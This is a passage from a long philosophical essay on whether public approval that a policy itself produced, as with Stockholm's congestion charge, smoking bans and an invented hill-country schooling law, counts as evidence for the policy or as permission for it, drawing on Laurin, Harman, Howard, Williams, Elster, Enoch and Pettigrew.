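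People were no better at noticing how their driving had changed. In 2006, 24 per cent of car owners said the charge had made them drive across the boundary less often. Their answers imply a fall of 5 to 10 per cent in car trips, but traffic counts showed that private trips had fallen by about 30 per cent. Drivers had not noticed around three quarters of the reduction.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges an older program by interviewing the people who lived through it. Suppose a researcher asks elderly hill residents whether they objected when the lowland schools opened, and most say they didn't. They may be honest but wrong, so the researcher would do better to look for petitions, letters or school attendance records from the 1960s. Testimony about events, such as a caning, may well be more reliable than testimony about one's own past opinions, but the Stockholm surveys did not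 test that.

### Opinion on the day a policy starts

In Stockholm, months or years passed between surveys, and too much happened in that time to tell why opinions changed. The psychologist Kristin Laurin avoided this problem in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) by comparing opinions just before and just after a change took effect. A ban's results on its first day cannot differ much from what people expected the day before, so if people already view it more favourably, they are probably rationalizing.

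Laurin's first case was San Francisco's 2014 ban on plastic water bottles, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. She recruited through Facebook and surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 the following week. The later group had a better opinion of the ban, and thought it less inconvenient and less of an infringement of people's rights. With samples this small, however, a difference has to be nearly half a standard deviation before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and such studies tend to exaggerate any effect they detect. The two groups might also have differed from the start.

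The next study, of Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, was larger and better designed. Laurin first asked smokers how often they smoked in those places, then asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and another 121 two days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, those asked before the ban gave the same frequency as before, while those asked after it remembered smoking there less than they had first reported. Laurin thinks they were playing down what the ban had taken from them.

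The smokers' forgotten cigarettes resemble the forgotten opinions in Stockholm. But forgetting cigarettes doesn't show that the smokers approved of the ban. Some may have been embarrassed to admit to a habit that had just become illegal, and a ban could cause that embarrassment even in people who still hated it.

For the last study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, about a week before his inauguration, and in the three days after it. They were nearly twice as likely to become more positive as to become more negative. This held even for people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration, which makes it unlikely that a good speech had won them over. The ratio does not measure how large the change was. It would be two to one even if 10 per cent of people became more positive, 5 per cent became more negative, and the rest kept the same opinion.

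Laurin also found the effect among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump. This is weaker evidence than it seems, given how poorly Stockholmers understood their own changes of mind. Someone who watched three days of respectful news coverage might have been influenced by it and still say she had learned nothing. The study also ended within days, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

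The three studies make it fairly likely that people start to rationalize a change very soon after it happens, but they don't show that rationalization produces anything as large as the rise in Stockholm, or that it works equally well for every policy. The Association for Psychological Science notes that support for abortion rights in the United States grew in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that established them, while attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

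### Policies that people cannot escape

People do not rationalize every restriction. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* describes two experiments in which participants read about a restriction on their freedom. Those told that it was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and cared less about the freedom they were losing. Those told that it was not certain reacted in the opposite way.

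The fall in support before Stockholm's trial fits this pattern. The charge was temporary and under attack, and a referendum could still abolish it. But the broken promise and bitter debate could explain the fall just as well.

If the result holds outside the laboratory, a government that rules out any repeal will get more approval than one that lets voters reconsider, even if their programs are equally good. Some parents in the hill country may have come to accept the language law only because they had no realistic hope of reversing it. A high approval rate would then be weaker evidence of a policy's success in places where people had less choice.

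Researchers can also see rationalization where there is none. In a common experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, and psychologists have concluded that the choice changed what they wanted. *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance* objects that the first ratings are imprecise. Someone who gave two records 7 out of 10 may have liked one of them slightly more all along, chosen it for that reason, and rated it more accurately the second time.

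The same mistake is possible with policies. If voters choose a policy that looked unpopular in earlier polls, they may have changed their minds once it was in force, or the polls may have missed support that was already there. Laurin's Ontario study largely avoids this objection because the smokers did not choose the day the ban began. The objection applies more strongly to Stockholm, because the charge might not have returned if voters had been less favourable.

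### A smoking ban that nobody enforced

A law that does almost nothing would help separate the effect of being in force from the effect of working. Depoorter and Tontrup (2023), in *Aspirational Laws in Action*, found one in a German bistro. Staff strictly enforced the national smoking ban in the main room but never in the second room, where guests smoked all the time. On some days the owners used a legal exemption and put up a sign that made smoking in the second room lawful. On other days they took the sign down, and smoking there was illegal.

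Depoorter and Tontrup randomly assigned these arrangements to days over three weekends. They observed 244 non-smoking guests or groups, counting each group once because its members usually left together. Guests who disliked smoke could sit in the main room, so the non-smokers in the second room did not much mind it.

When the ban applied and smokers broke it, these guests left earlier and spent less than when smoking was lawful. Yet the air was cleaner on those days, with about a fifth fewer particles, because some smokers held back. Neither the guests' sensitivity to smoke nor their views on smoking and health explained the difference. The ban seems to have given them a right, and they resented seeing others ignore it.

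So a law can make people less content without making their situation any worse, and dissatisfaction may be as poor a guide to a policy's merit as approval. People in Laurin's studies judged a new arrangement more favorably once it had taken effect, but the guests in the bistro judged the same smoke more harshly once a law forbade it. After a state declares a right to good schooling, parents may complain more than before, even if the schools have slightly improved.

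The experiment measured how long people stayed and what they spent, which may not reflect what they thought of the ban. Each arrangement also ran for only three days in a single bistro. Guests who came on the same day shared the same weather and noise, so the 244 observations contain less information than 244 independent ones would.

### Change over decades

Nearly everyone interviewed in Stockholm could, in principle, remember the city without the congestion charge, but the comparison soon became harder to make. Eliasson points out that 20 to 25 per cent of the workforce change or start jobs in any year and 15 to 20 per cent of the population move house, so fewer and fewer people have a journey from before the charge to compare with their present one. A school system lasts much longer, and the people who could compare it with what came before eventually die.

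Approval can then rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20 per cent of the hill people who finished school before 1960 approve of the lowland schools, that 70 per cent of those who went through the new schools do, and that nobody's opinion ever changes. In 1960 approval among adults is 20 per cent. By 2020 the older group makes up only a tenth of adults, and approval is 65 per cent, the same figure as in the ministry's survey. An official comparing the two figures might conclude that the hill people had been won over, when approval had risen only because people who went through the new schools had replaced older people who had died.

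Researchers can detect this with old surveys that record people's ages, which let them follow each generation separately. Finding out why the younger generation approves is harder. The schools may have given them better lives, the schoolbooks may have persuaded them, as China's new textbooks did to some extent, or younger people may favour what they have always known.

Comparing the hills with the neighbouring country, where the schools taught in both languages, would help here. If 70 per cent of young adults in that country approve of their bilingual schools, and 70 per cent of young people in the hills approve of their monolingual ones, each group may simply be endorsing the system it grew up with. Both systems might deserve that approval, but nobody could use it to tell which was better.

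## Can approval that a program produced count in its favour?

Young people in the hills approve of schools that teach in one language, while those across the border approve of schools that teach in two. If each group approves because its schools formed its tastes, it is unclear whether that approval should count in the schools' favour. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through examples of parents and children, since parents also help form the people who will later judge them.

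### Dworkin's wager and Rawls's patient

A mother makes her son practise the piano. He complains for years, but at thirty he is glad that she insisted. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin called the approval she was counting on "future-oriented consent". In a 1983 passage that Howard (2015) quotes in *Transforming Others*, Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that children will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. He emphasises what a child will come to welcome over what the child welcomes now.

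Dworkin called this a limitation on parents' power, which suggests that parents may not impose things their children will never accept. Howard tests the bolder claim that predicted approval is enough to make a decision permissible. On this view, a mother may act on a decision about her son now if she can predict that he will one day endorse it, reasonably and with adequate knowledge of his situation. Requiring reason and knowledge excludes people who are glad only because somebody deceived them. Howard asks for endorsement because it is doubtful that anyone can consent to something that has already happened, and because people can accept a decision, or like its results, without thinking it was right.

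Future-oriented consent might appeal strongly to a perfectionist government. Such a government usually has to defend its view of the good life against citizens who disagree, but with future-oriented consent it could claim to be anticipating their own verdict. Howard makes a similar point about parents. When people disagree about what is best for a child, looking to the child's later attitudes seems to avoid the dispute. But a person's endorsement can answer only a complaint on her own behalf. If a hill graduate is glad of her schooling, her approval does not answer the complaint of a printer of hill-language books who lost his living.

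John Rawls raised a case that makes the bolder claim look much less plausible. As Howard retells it, a psychiatrist is deciding whether to give a patient an involuntary treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make her abandon one philosophical belief for another. She may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks her later endorsement has no bearing on whether the psychiatrist was justified. Suppose the psychiatrist defends the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it. If we ask why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have treated her. This explains her gladness but gives no reason to think that the treatment is right.

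### Why being glad later proves so little

A psychiatrist tampered with the mind of Rawls's patient, but Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, finds a similar gap between later approval and good reasons even in people whose minds nobody has tampered with.

She starts with an example of good reasoning. One evening she has to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She predicts that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. Being glad here means preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise.

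Suppose a fourteen-year-old is wondering whether to have a baby. She expects that if she does, she will love the child and be glad he exists, so she concludes that she should conceive now. Her reasoning has the same form as Harman's, and her prediction is probably correct, yet almost everyone thinks she should wait.

To find the mistake, Harman looks for a principle that would support both arguments, and calls it Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should already prefer an outcome if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be no worse informed, and no worse at judging what is valuable, than she is now. Someone who accepts this can argue from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should prefer to do it now", and from there to "I should do it".

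Reflection for Desires is false because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and so can change without anyone learning anything. At thirty, the teenage mother loves her fifteen-year-old son and reasonably prefers a world that contains him, though she can agree that her life would have gone better if she had waited. At fourteen she did not yet love him, so she had no such reason to conceive, and the same preference would have been unreasonable. The principle is tempting because something similar seems to hold for beliefs. If a woman knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, she will reasonably believe that it rained in Oslo today, she may as well believe it now, because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth about today's rain will not change overnight.

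Harman's other main example is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, must decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. If they decline, Stevie will probably grow up to value a life shaped by deafness and Deaf culture, and they will love him as he is. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because deafness rules out more than it makes possible. Howard does not share this intuition and notes that many Deaf people object to calling the implant a cure.

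The case of the teenage mother alone refutes the principle. Harman needs the deafness case for a further claim, that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The teenager's case can't support that claim, because her choice was at least better for her son, who would otherwise not exist.

Harman's example closest to a state program is a woman who is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind what others call her laziness, and she likes to challenge authority. The army would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and lead her to value those traits, so she can predict that she would be glad she joined. Harman grants that concluding from this that she should join may look like good reasoning, but rejects it on the same grounds as the teenager's. Her preference for having joined would be reasonable once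 she was a soldier, but it doesn't follow that it is reasonable for her now.

Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually a good sign that one chose well. When she chooses to work on her paper, the fact that things will go better if she works makes the choice right and also makes her glad afterwards. In such cases, expecting to be glad is a reason to believe that one should act. That reason loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, or if it would come from love for somebody or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

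Several of these defeaters are likely to apply to people who grew up under a long-running program. Hill schoolbooks may have left out the canings. A woman who has thought in the lowland language since she was six may be unable to identify with the farmer she would otherwise have been. If she met her husband at a lowland university, she can hardly wish the schools had never existed, since her children would not have been born. After sixty years, something like this is probably true of most hill families, because the schools changed where people worked and whom they met. These families have a good personal reason to be glad of the program, whether or not it was a good one.

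Such a graduate may also reason that because she is glad of her schooling, her gladness is reasonable and her case is not special, today's children should have the same schools. Some deaf adults have argued against implants in a similar way. Harman says the mistake is to assume that if a preference is reasonable for someone whose character has already formed, it must have been reasonable beforehand. A critic can therefore oppose the schools without claiming that the graduate is wrong to be glad of her life.

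### The clown's legs

Harman's teenager chooses for herself, but a state chooses for other people. Howard studies choices of this second kind, and she thinks that Rawls dismissed later endorsement too quickly. A person's values always have causes, such as her upbringing, her friendships and her body, so the fact that somebody else's decision caused an endorsement isn't enough to discredit it. Parents shape their children's values without permission all the time, and few people think that education should leave those values untouched. Howard thinks that a patient's endorsement of her treatment counts for little if the psychiatrist simply implanted it, but may count for something if her new values developed over time and she can now give independent reasons for them.

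This reply works better for pupils than for adults. A six-year-old has few settled convictions to override, and some adult has to shape her. A hill villager who was forty in 1960 already had convictions about his language, and a program that changed them would have been closer to what the psychiatrist did. Relying on the reasons people give is also risky, because a school that teaches a conclusion usually teaches arguments for it too.

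Howard agrees with Rawls that predicted endorsement cannot justify a decision by itself. One of her examples, taken from the journalist A. J. Liebling, is an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. The clown said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard imagines that the father's own father had done the same to him and that the father was glad of it, so he could predict his son's gratitude with some confidence. His prediction would have been right, but it would not have made breaking the boy's legs permissible.

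Whatever his values are, the father has to admit that he is deliberately closing off most of his son's other options, and Howard's argument relies on this. His son's later gladness may therefore be an adaptive preference, and the father can't tell whether his son will really endorse the decision or only make the best of it. Howard's argument doesn't require the premise that a comic walk is worse than an ordinary one, which a man who loves his clownish gait would reject.

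Howard then asks what the son would have thought if his father had left his legs alone. The son would have been glad of that too, and his gladness would not have been open to similar doubt. So the father should refrain, but he can work this out from his son's attitudes only by considering both futures. More generally, Howard requires anyone who appeals to a person's later attitudes to consider those the person would have in all the relevant possible futures. A decision has the clearest support when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative.

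Often the comparison does not show which choice is better. Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out of it, so he would regret either choice. Stevie, by contrast, would reasonably be glad of whichever choice his parents made.

The hill schools are like Stevie's case. The table starts from the 70 per cent approval on each side of the border and adds invented figures for what each group thinks of the other system.

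| | Approve of lowland-only schools | Approve of two-language schools |
|---|---|---|
| People raised in lowland-only schools | 70% | 25% |
| People raised in two-language schools | 20% | 70% |

If the government adopts the lowland program, the people it produces will mostly approve of the program, and if it rejects the program and teaches in both languages, they will mostly approve of the rejection. The ministry could therefore have announced a success in 2020 whatever the government had decided in 1960. An official who surveys only the hills sees only approval of the policy that was adopted, and has no reason to notice the problem. Nobody can interview the people a rejected program would have produced, and people in a similar neighbouring country are about the best substitute.

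Harman also rejects the inference that the government could not have gone wrong. The fourteen-year-old will be glad whether she conceives now or waits and has a different child in her twenties, but it is still unreasonable for her to conceive now. Howard agrees that a tie between the attitudes does not make the options equally good, and says that parents must then deliberate on other grounds. In the hills, those grounds would include incomes and whether children can talk to their grandmothers.

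Choosing the option with the stronger approval does not work either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely support her family. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will be intensely glad she did, because she will love the child. If she does not, she will be only mildly glad, since people seldom feel strongly about having been prudent. Even so, she should not have the child. Similarly, pupils might approve more warmly of schools that taught them to love the nation than of schools that taught them to argue, even if the second kind gave them better lives.

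People might also endorse a program that they would have regretted not having, even though adopting it was a mistake. Harman leaves open whether one should do whatever one would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. This rule would fail if people could reasonably regret a choice that was right and best in every way they should care about, but she has no clear example of such a choice. Howard accepts a version of the rule.

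A more ordinary worry about state programs is that the same government may influence opinion in both futures. If lowland television reaches the hills either way, people who went to two-language schools might have learned from the broadcasts to regret it.

### When power produces its own acceptance

According to Aytac's *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022), the philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. A tyrant who keeps order by terror does not meet this requirement. But a state might teach its subjects to accept whatever justification it gives them. Williams therefore added the Critical Theory Principle, which discounts people's acceptance of a justification if the coercive power being justified made them accept it.

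His reason was that such a justification is circular. If pupils believe their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and trust the instructors because that society gave them authority, they have no independent way to assess the instructors. Williams wrote that when a person learns that somebody's power is the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim, she has no reason to go on accepting it. A hill graduate who approves of the schools only because her teachers praised them fails this test. One who has also compared her life with that of her cousins across the border may pass, because her teachers' praise is not her sole reason.

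Aytac argues that the principle is too broad to detect domination, which is what Williams meant it to do. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders, and this gives everybody else a sense of shared identity with the ruler. These insiders accept the ruler's justification out of loyalty. The ruler's power produced their acceptance, so on Williams's principle it does not count, although the ruler never coerced them. Aytac compares them to a citizen who becomes careless about her safety after a police officer arrests an attacker. The arrest has distorted her beliefs, but the officer does not dominate her.

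Aytac would therefore discount people's acceptance only if the state also exercised the power in question over them, directly or indirectly. The revised principle would still cover indoctrination in compulsory schools, because the state forces pupils to attend. It would also cover censorship, because the state keeps information from people in order to manipulate them.

In the invented country, the insiders could be lowlanders who take pride in the spread of their language. If the language law put no pressure on them, their approval would still count under Aytac's revision. That may be the right result if we want to know whether the state dominates lowlanders. But approval based on lowland pride is poor evidence of whether the schools were good for hill people, and Aytac also describes the insiders' acceptance as a bias. Williams's broader version is therefore the better warning for anyone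 judging a program.

Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, uses the principle as a filter for unreliable beliefs. He argues that powerful people should not be judges in their own affairs, and that we should distrust the beliefs they spread in support of their position. He compares this to academic publishing, where a journal editor would be reckless to rely on a scholar's review of her own paper, even if she happened to be its best critic.

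A paper can be excellent even if its author wrote the review. Rossi accepts that, similarly, discrediting a justification for an institution gives us some reason to withdraw support that rested on it, but does not show that the institution is bad. If schoolbooks produced the approval of the hill schools, that approval no longer counts as a reason to think the schools were good, but its origin is no reason to think they were bad.

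Every society passes its values on to its children, often without any faulty reasoning, so Rossi needs a way to decide which beliefs are suspect. He looks at how unequally a society distributes power. The more power one group holds, the less we should trust that group's account of why the arrangement is right. He would therefore be very suspicious of approval in the hills for a law the lowland majority imposed, and much less suspicious of approval for a library that a town of equals voted to fund.

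The political theorists Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene take the opposite view. As Rossi reports, they follow the sociologist Max Weber and argue that people's support counts even if power generated it. Greene values a stable order that needs little brutality or intimidation, and people's belief that their rulers share their values helps to sustain such an order. The benefit is real, since a government whose citizens accept its schools will need fewer fines and probably fewer canings. That is a reason to welcome their acceptance, but it is little evidence of whether the schools gave pupils better lives than another kind would have.

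Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that anyone can apply Williams's test. He takes the test to be whether people would still accept a regime if it had no force behind it. There may be no clear answer, because a citizen who had not been indoctrinated would accept the regime in some imaginable circumstances and reject it in others. For a hill graduate, the answer might depend on whether we imagine her with two-language schooling or no schooling.

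Newey also points out that pupils may have no choice about learning Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, at school. This does not invalidate their acceptance of the law. So state teaching alone cannot discredit people's acceptance of what they were taught.

However, if Boyle's law were badly wrong, physicists in many countries would have noticed and schools would probably have stopped teaching it. Pupils can also check it roughly with a syringe and a pressure gauge. By contrast, a ministry might praise its own language policy whether or not the policy was any good. To decide how much an induced opinion is worth, we need to ask how likely people would have been to hold it if it were false.

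### How far approval should change our minds

A critic might claim that approval that a program produced is no evidence that the program was good, that it is weak evidence, or that it cannot give the state permission to run the program, however good the evidence is. Some arithmetic helps to decide between the first two claims.

Suppose 100 programs are good and 100 are bad, so before any survey each has a 50 per cent chance of being good. Suppose also that 85 of the good programs win majority approval. If bad programs seldom lead people to approve of them, perhaps 25 of the bad ones win it too. Then 85 of the 110 approved programs are good, and approval raises the probability that a program is good from 50 to 77 per cent. But if programs strongly shape the people who judge them, perhaps 75 of the bad ones win approval. Then only 85 of the 160 approved programs are good, and approval raises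 the probability to just 53 per cent.

| Bad programs that win approval | Probability that an approved program is good | Probability that a program without approval is good |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in 100 | 77% | 17% |
| 75 in 100 | 53% | 38% |
| 85 in 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 95 in 100 | 47% | 75% |

So induced approval is no evidence either way only if good and bad programs are equally likely to win it, as in the third row. That would be something of a coincidence. If people's real experience of a program has even a small influence on what they say, their approval is usually weak evidence in its favour. But approval could be evidence against a program if governments spend most on praising their worst policies, as in the last row.

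When a program can easily win approval, failing to win it is more informative than winning it. In the second row, approval raises the probability by only 3 points, but failing to win approval lowers it by 12. If the hill schools had sixty years to win over their pupils and most of those pupils still condemned them, that would be a bad sign. This gives some support to Dworkin's idea that later approval limits what parents may do.

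Interviewing more people does little to solve the problem. A survey of 10,000 hill residents would measure approval more precisely than one of 1,000, but it would not show how many bad programs would have won the same majority. To estimate that, researchers need other data, such as approval of policies that other evidence shows to have failed. The Stockholm surveys are a hint that the number could be high, since support for the congestion charge rose steeply even among people who thought it did nothing to reduce congestion.

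Approval can also duplicate evidence we already have. Suppose a hill graduate approves of the schools because they led to a well-paid job. If the ministry counts the rise in incomes and her approval as separate benefits, it counts her salary twice. Her opinion adds more if it reflects things missing from the ministry's figures, such as whether she felt at home in either language.

### Evidence is not permission

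Suppose a man repaints his neighbour's house green while she is on holiday. He knows her taste well, and she loves the result. Her delight is excellent evidence that green was a good choice, and he did nothing to change her taste. But he still had no right to paint her house without asking.

If a homeowner's later approval could give a painter the right to paint her house without asking, then a painter with a drug that made people love green would have the right to paint every house in the street. Similarly, a state that was better at changing minds would have permission that a less persuasive state lacked, even if their programs were equally good. So approval that a program produced cannot give the state permission to run it, even when that approval is good evidence that the program improved people's lives.

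Harman makes a related distinction when she says that future gladness can be a good reason to think one should act without being what makes the act right. Howard allows exceptions. If a person would be glad she had sung at a karaoke night and would regret not singing, that may be reason enough for her to sing. But she is choosing for herself, and Howard thinks that when parents choose for a child, the child's predicted attitudes mostly point to some other reason for the decision, which the parents may not fully understand.

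Later approval still has some moral effect. A woman whose teachers caned her can forgive them, or decide not to claim compensation, and either decision changes what the state owes her. But she cannot retroactively give the state the permission it lacked when she was seven, or forgive the teachers on her sister's behalf.

A defender of the hill schools can fairly reply that no school has ever had valid permission from its six-year-olds. The two-language schools across the border did not have it either, so its absence cannot explain why the lowland schools are worse. Permission to educate a child has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from her parents or a fair political process. The government could have asked the hill parents in 1960, who were adults the new schools had not shaped. If they had refused, their grandchildren's approval in 2020 would not have turned that refusal into permission.

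## Which changes of preference deserve authority?

People's approval of a program cannot give the state permission to run it if the program produced that approval, but ignoring everyone whom a program has changed would be absurd. Every preference has causes outside the person who holds it, so we need a test for which causes matter.

Two more people from the hill country can help compare the tests philosophers have proposed. At seven, a girl would rather herd goats than learn to read. The law forces her to go to school, and at thirty she reads novels and is glad it did. A woman of forty has spoken the hill language all her life. Officials hold her for two years in a re-education centre, where lecturers call it a language for backward people and guards punish her for using it. She comes out sincerely ashamed of it and refuses to speak it even to her mother, who speaks nothing else.

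The state overrode both the pupil and the villager, and both now sincerely approve of what it did. But most people would trust the pupil's verdict far more than the villager's, and a good test should explain why.

### Asking people who have lived both ways

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill leaves the ranking of two pleasures to people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the better pleasure. If we extend this test from pleasures to ways of living, the pupil is a competent judge. She has lived both without reading and with it, and she prefers to read.

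Unfortunately, the villager also qualifies. She loved the hill language for decades and now despises it, so she knows both attitudes from experience. Mill's partial answer was that hostile surroundings or neglect could destroy a person's capacity for the higher pleasures. The centre may have destroyed the villager's ability to enjoy a hill song. But an opponent of schooling can claim that books destroyed the pupil's ability to enjoy a long evening of storytelling. To decide between these claims, we would already need to know which capacities are worth having.

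Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on what people report after an experience has changed them. She imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it is glad they did, none of them seems deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. Someone who doesn't know what is inside can still reasonably believe that opening it would be good. In the same way, hill parents who cannot read can learn from literate people that reading is worth the trouble.

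Since people can reasonably be glad of a life that was worse for them, Harman suggests asking people why they say a change improved their lives. If a mother says parenthood improved her life, and her main reason is that her son would otherwise not exist, we should doubt her claim. If she has considered what she gained, what she lost and what she would have done instead, we no longer have that reason to doubt her.

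The pupil might answer Harman's questions by describing contracts she understood and letters she could write herself. The villager might say that the hill language is crude and holds children back. She learned this view from the lecturers, but it would still satisfy Harman's questions because it is a judgment about value rather than an attachment to her own life. Harman does not claim to detect every distortion, and her box example also includes an independent check, that people's lives seem better afterwards. A visitor who watched the villager sit in silence with her mother might doubt that the villager's life had improved.

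### How the preference formed

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster looked for faults in how preferences form. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if a person had unconsciously adjusted it to the available options. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

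In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, which works only as long as the person does not recognise it. If Aesop's fox admitted that he disliked the grapes because he could not reach them, he would have no reason to think them sour.

The pupil passes this test. She knows that the law forced her to learn, and knowing it does not spoil her pleasure in a novel. The villager fails if her contempt began as a way to make the punishments bearable and she now believes that she simply saw the truth about the language. But if she says that the guards broke her and were right to, she is hiding nothing from herself, and Colburn's test gives us no reason to discount her opinion, although the guards treated her just as badly.

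Elster's version is also too broad. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that unconscious causes help shape many of our preferences, perhaps all of them. One of his examples is a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. Enoch thinks there is something irrational about this, because she changed her mind when wanting the impossible was painful, not because philosophy had turned out to be better. It is a little like believing that the number of stars is even because somebody offered you money to believe it. But her life may go better for the change, and Enoch sees no reason to think the new preference is any less her own.

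He also insists on specifying which options a preference ranks. Suppose the teenager ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. If she now chooses philosophy over law, she has not adapted, because she always ranked philosophy above law. She has adapted only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a hill parent who prefers lowland schools to no schools may have chosen the better of two options. A parent who has come to prefer lowland schools to two-language schools only because nobody offers two-language schools has adapted. The ministry asked both parents only whether they approved, so it could not tell which of them had adapted.

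### Whether the preference serves flourishing

Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader judge preferences partly by their content. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do and be, and gives less weight to preferences that conflict with them. Her list includes health, ties to other people and the use of one's mind, and she specifically mentions literacy. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader distrusts a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and is one the person might well give up after thinking it over in better conditions. She wants aid workers to discuss such preferences with people rather than override them.

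On this approach, the pupil's love of reading is unobjectionable, but her wish at seven to stay with the goats looks suspect. The villager's shame cuts her off from her mother and her own past, and she developed it in a place that was bad for almost anyone. The approach therefore distinguishes well between the two women.

But the content of a preference cannot show whether it is the person's own. If the guards had beaten a man until he gave up a vicious prejudice, his new opinion would be better than his old one. Enoch argues that a preference produced by unjust methods is not fully the person's own, however good it is. He adds that almost any preference could be a person's own if it had the right history. This objection applies only to people who use flourishing to decide which preferences are authentic, and Khader does not.

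The approach also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what flourishing is. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) opposes using the idea of adaptive preference to dismiss what disabled people want. Many disabled people report that they value their lives as they are. Someone who already regards disability as a loss can attribute all these reports to adaptation, and then the people with the most experience of disability can never prove that person wrong. Barnes (2016) stresses that discussing a marginalised group raises problems of knowledge that other topics do not. A lowland official could dismiss hill people in the same way. If he assumes that their language is worthless, he can treat every hill person who wants to keep it as someone who has adapted to a narrow life and needs re-education.

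Barnes's objection does not require us to accept every report of contentment. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, rejects sweeping claims by either mainstream or disability bioethicists that disabled people misjudge their own well-being. He argues that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports such claims. His argument still allows us to doubt a particular person's report for a specific reason.

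The philosopher Jessica Begon adds that a preference can be a bad guide to what society owes a person without being irrational or a bad guide to her interests. A government could then set the preference aside without insulting her. The villager may be right that she would be happier if she never heard the hill language again. The state may still owe her the right to use it in court, because people should not lose an entitlement by learning not to want it.

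### Whether injustice shaped it

Enoch proposes that a preference is not fully a person's own if it formed under conditions that violated her rights. His main example is a wowho goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, in a community that expects this of women. She may endorse her sacrifice wholeheartedly, but Enoch thinks her endorsement could simply show how deep the oppression goes.

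Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed forcible state intervention because the practice was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch objects that Mill treated the women's consent as settling the matter without asking what had shaped their will, but he does not claim that the state should have intervened. Enoch uses "sovereignty" to mean having the final say over matters such as one's own marriage or meals, and a person can have it even when the preferences that guide her are not fully hers.

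An injustice makes a preference less a person's own only if it shapes the preference in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little except a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but Enoch thinks the love is still the man's own, because the injustice of his captivity had little to do with it. Enoch also treats ownership as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

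These refinements fit the two cases. Even if a teacher wronged the pupil by caning her, the pupil probably came to love reading because of the books, much as the prisoner came to love the piano. But the villager's contempt grew out of the punishments. Enoch allows that she could later make the contempt her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and then endorsing it.

Pettigrew (2024) offers counterexamples in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* In one, a gay man in a homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. He cannot fight the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists and comes to value acting together for its own sake. Oppression directly shaped this new preference, but it seems to be his own.

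Pettigrew also thinks that Enoch's test may be circular. Imagine a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and raises each to want moderate versions of the roles it offers them, so that everyone gets what they want. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether these preferences deserve to count, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter. Anyone judging a program also faces a practical difficulty, because if we must know whether the hill schools were unjust before we can decide how much their graduates' approval is worth, that approval can't help us much in finding out. In reply to a related worry, Enoch says that we can often rely on clear cases of injustice. Detaining a woman for her language is a clear case, but a law that makes the lowland language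 the only language of schooling may not be.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew proposes looking at exactly how a preference was formed. Someone may become self-denying because her family punishes her for wanting things, and actually wanting little is safer than pretending to. Someone else may value only productive work because she has never come across another view. Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who never wanted children but has a child under unjust pressure from a partner and society. While raising the child, Holt pays close attention to what parenthood involves and comes to see its value. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective.

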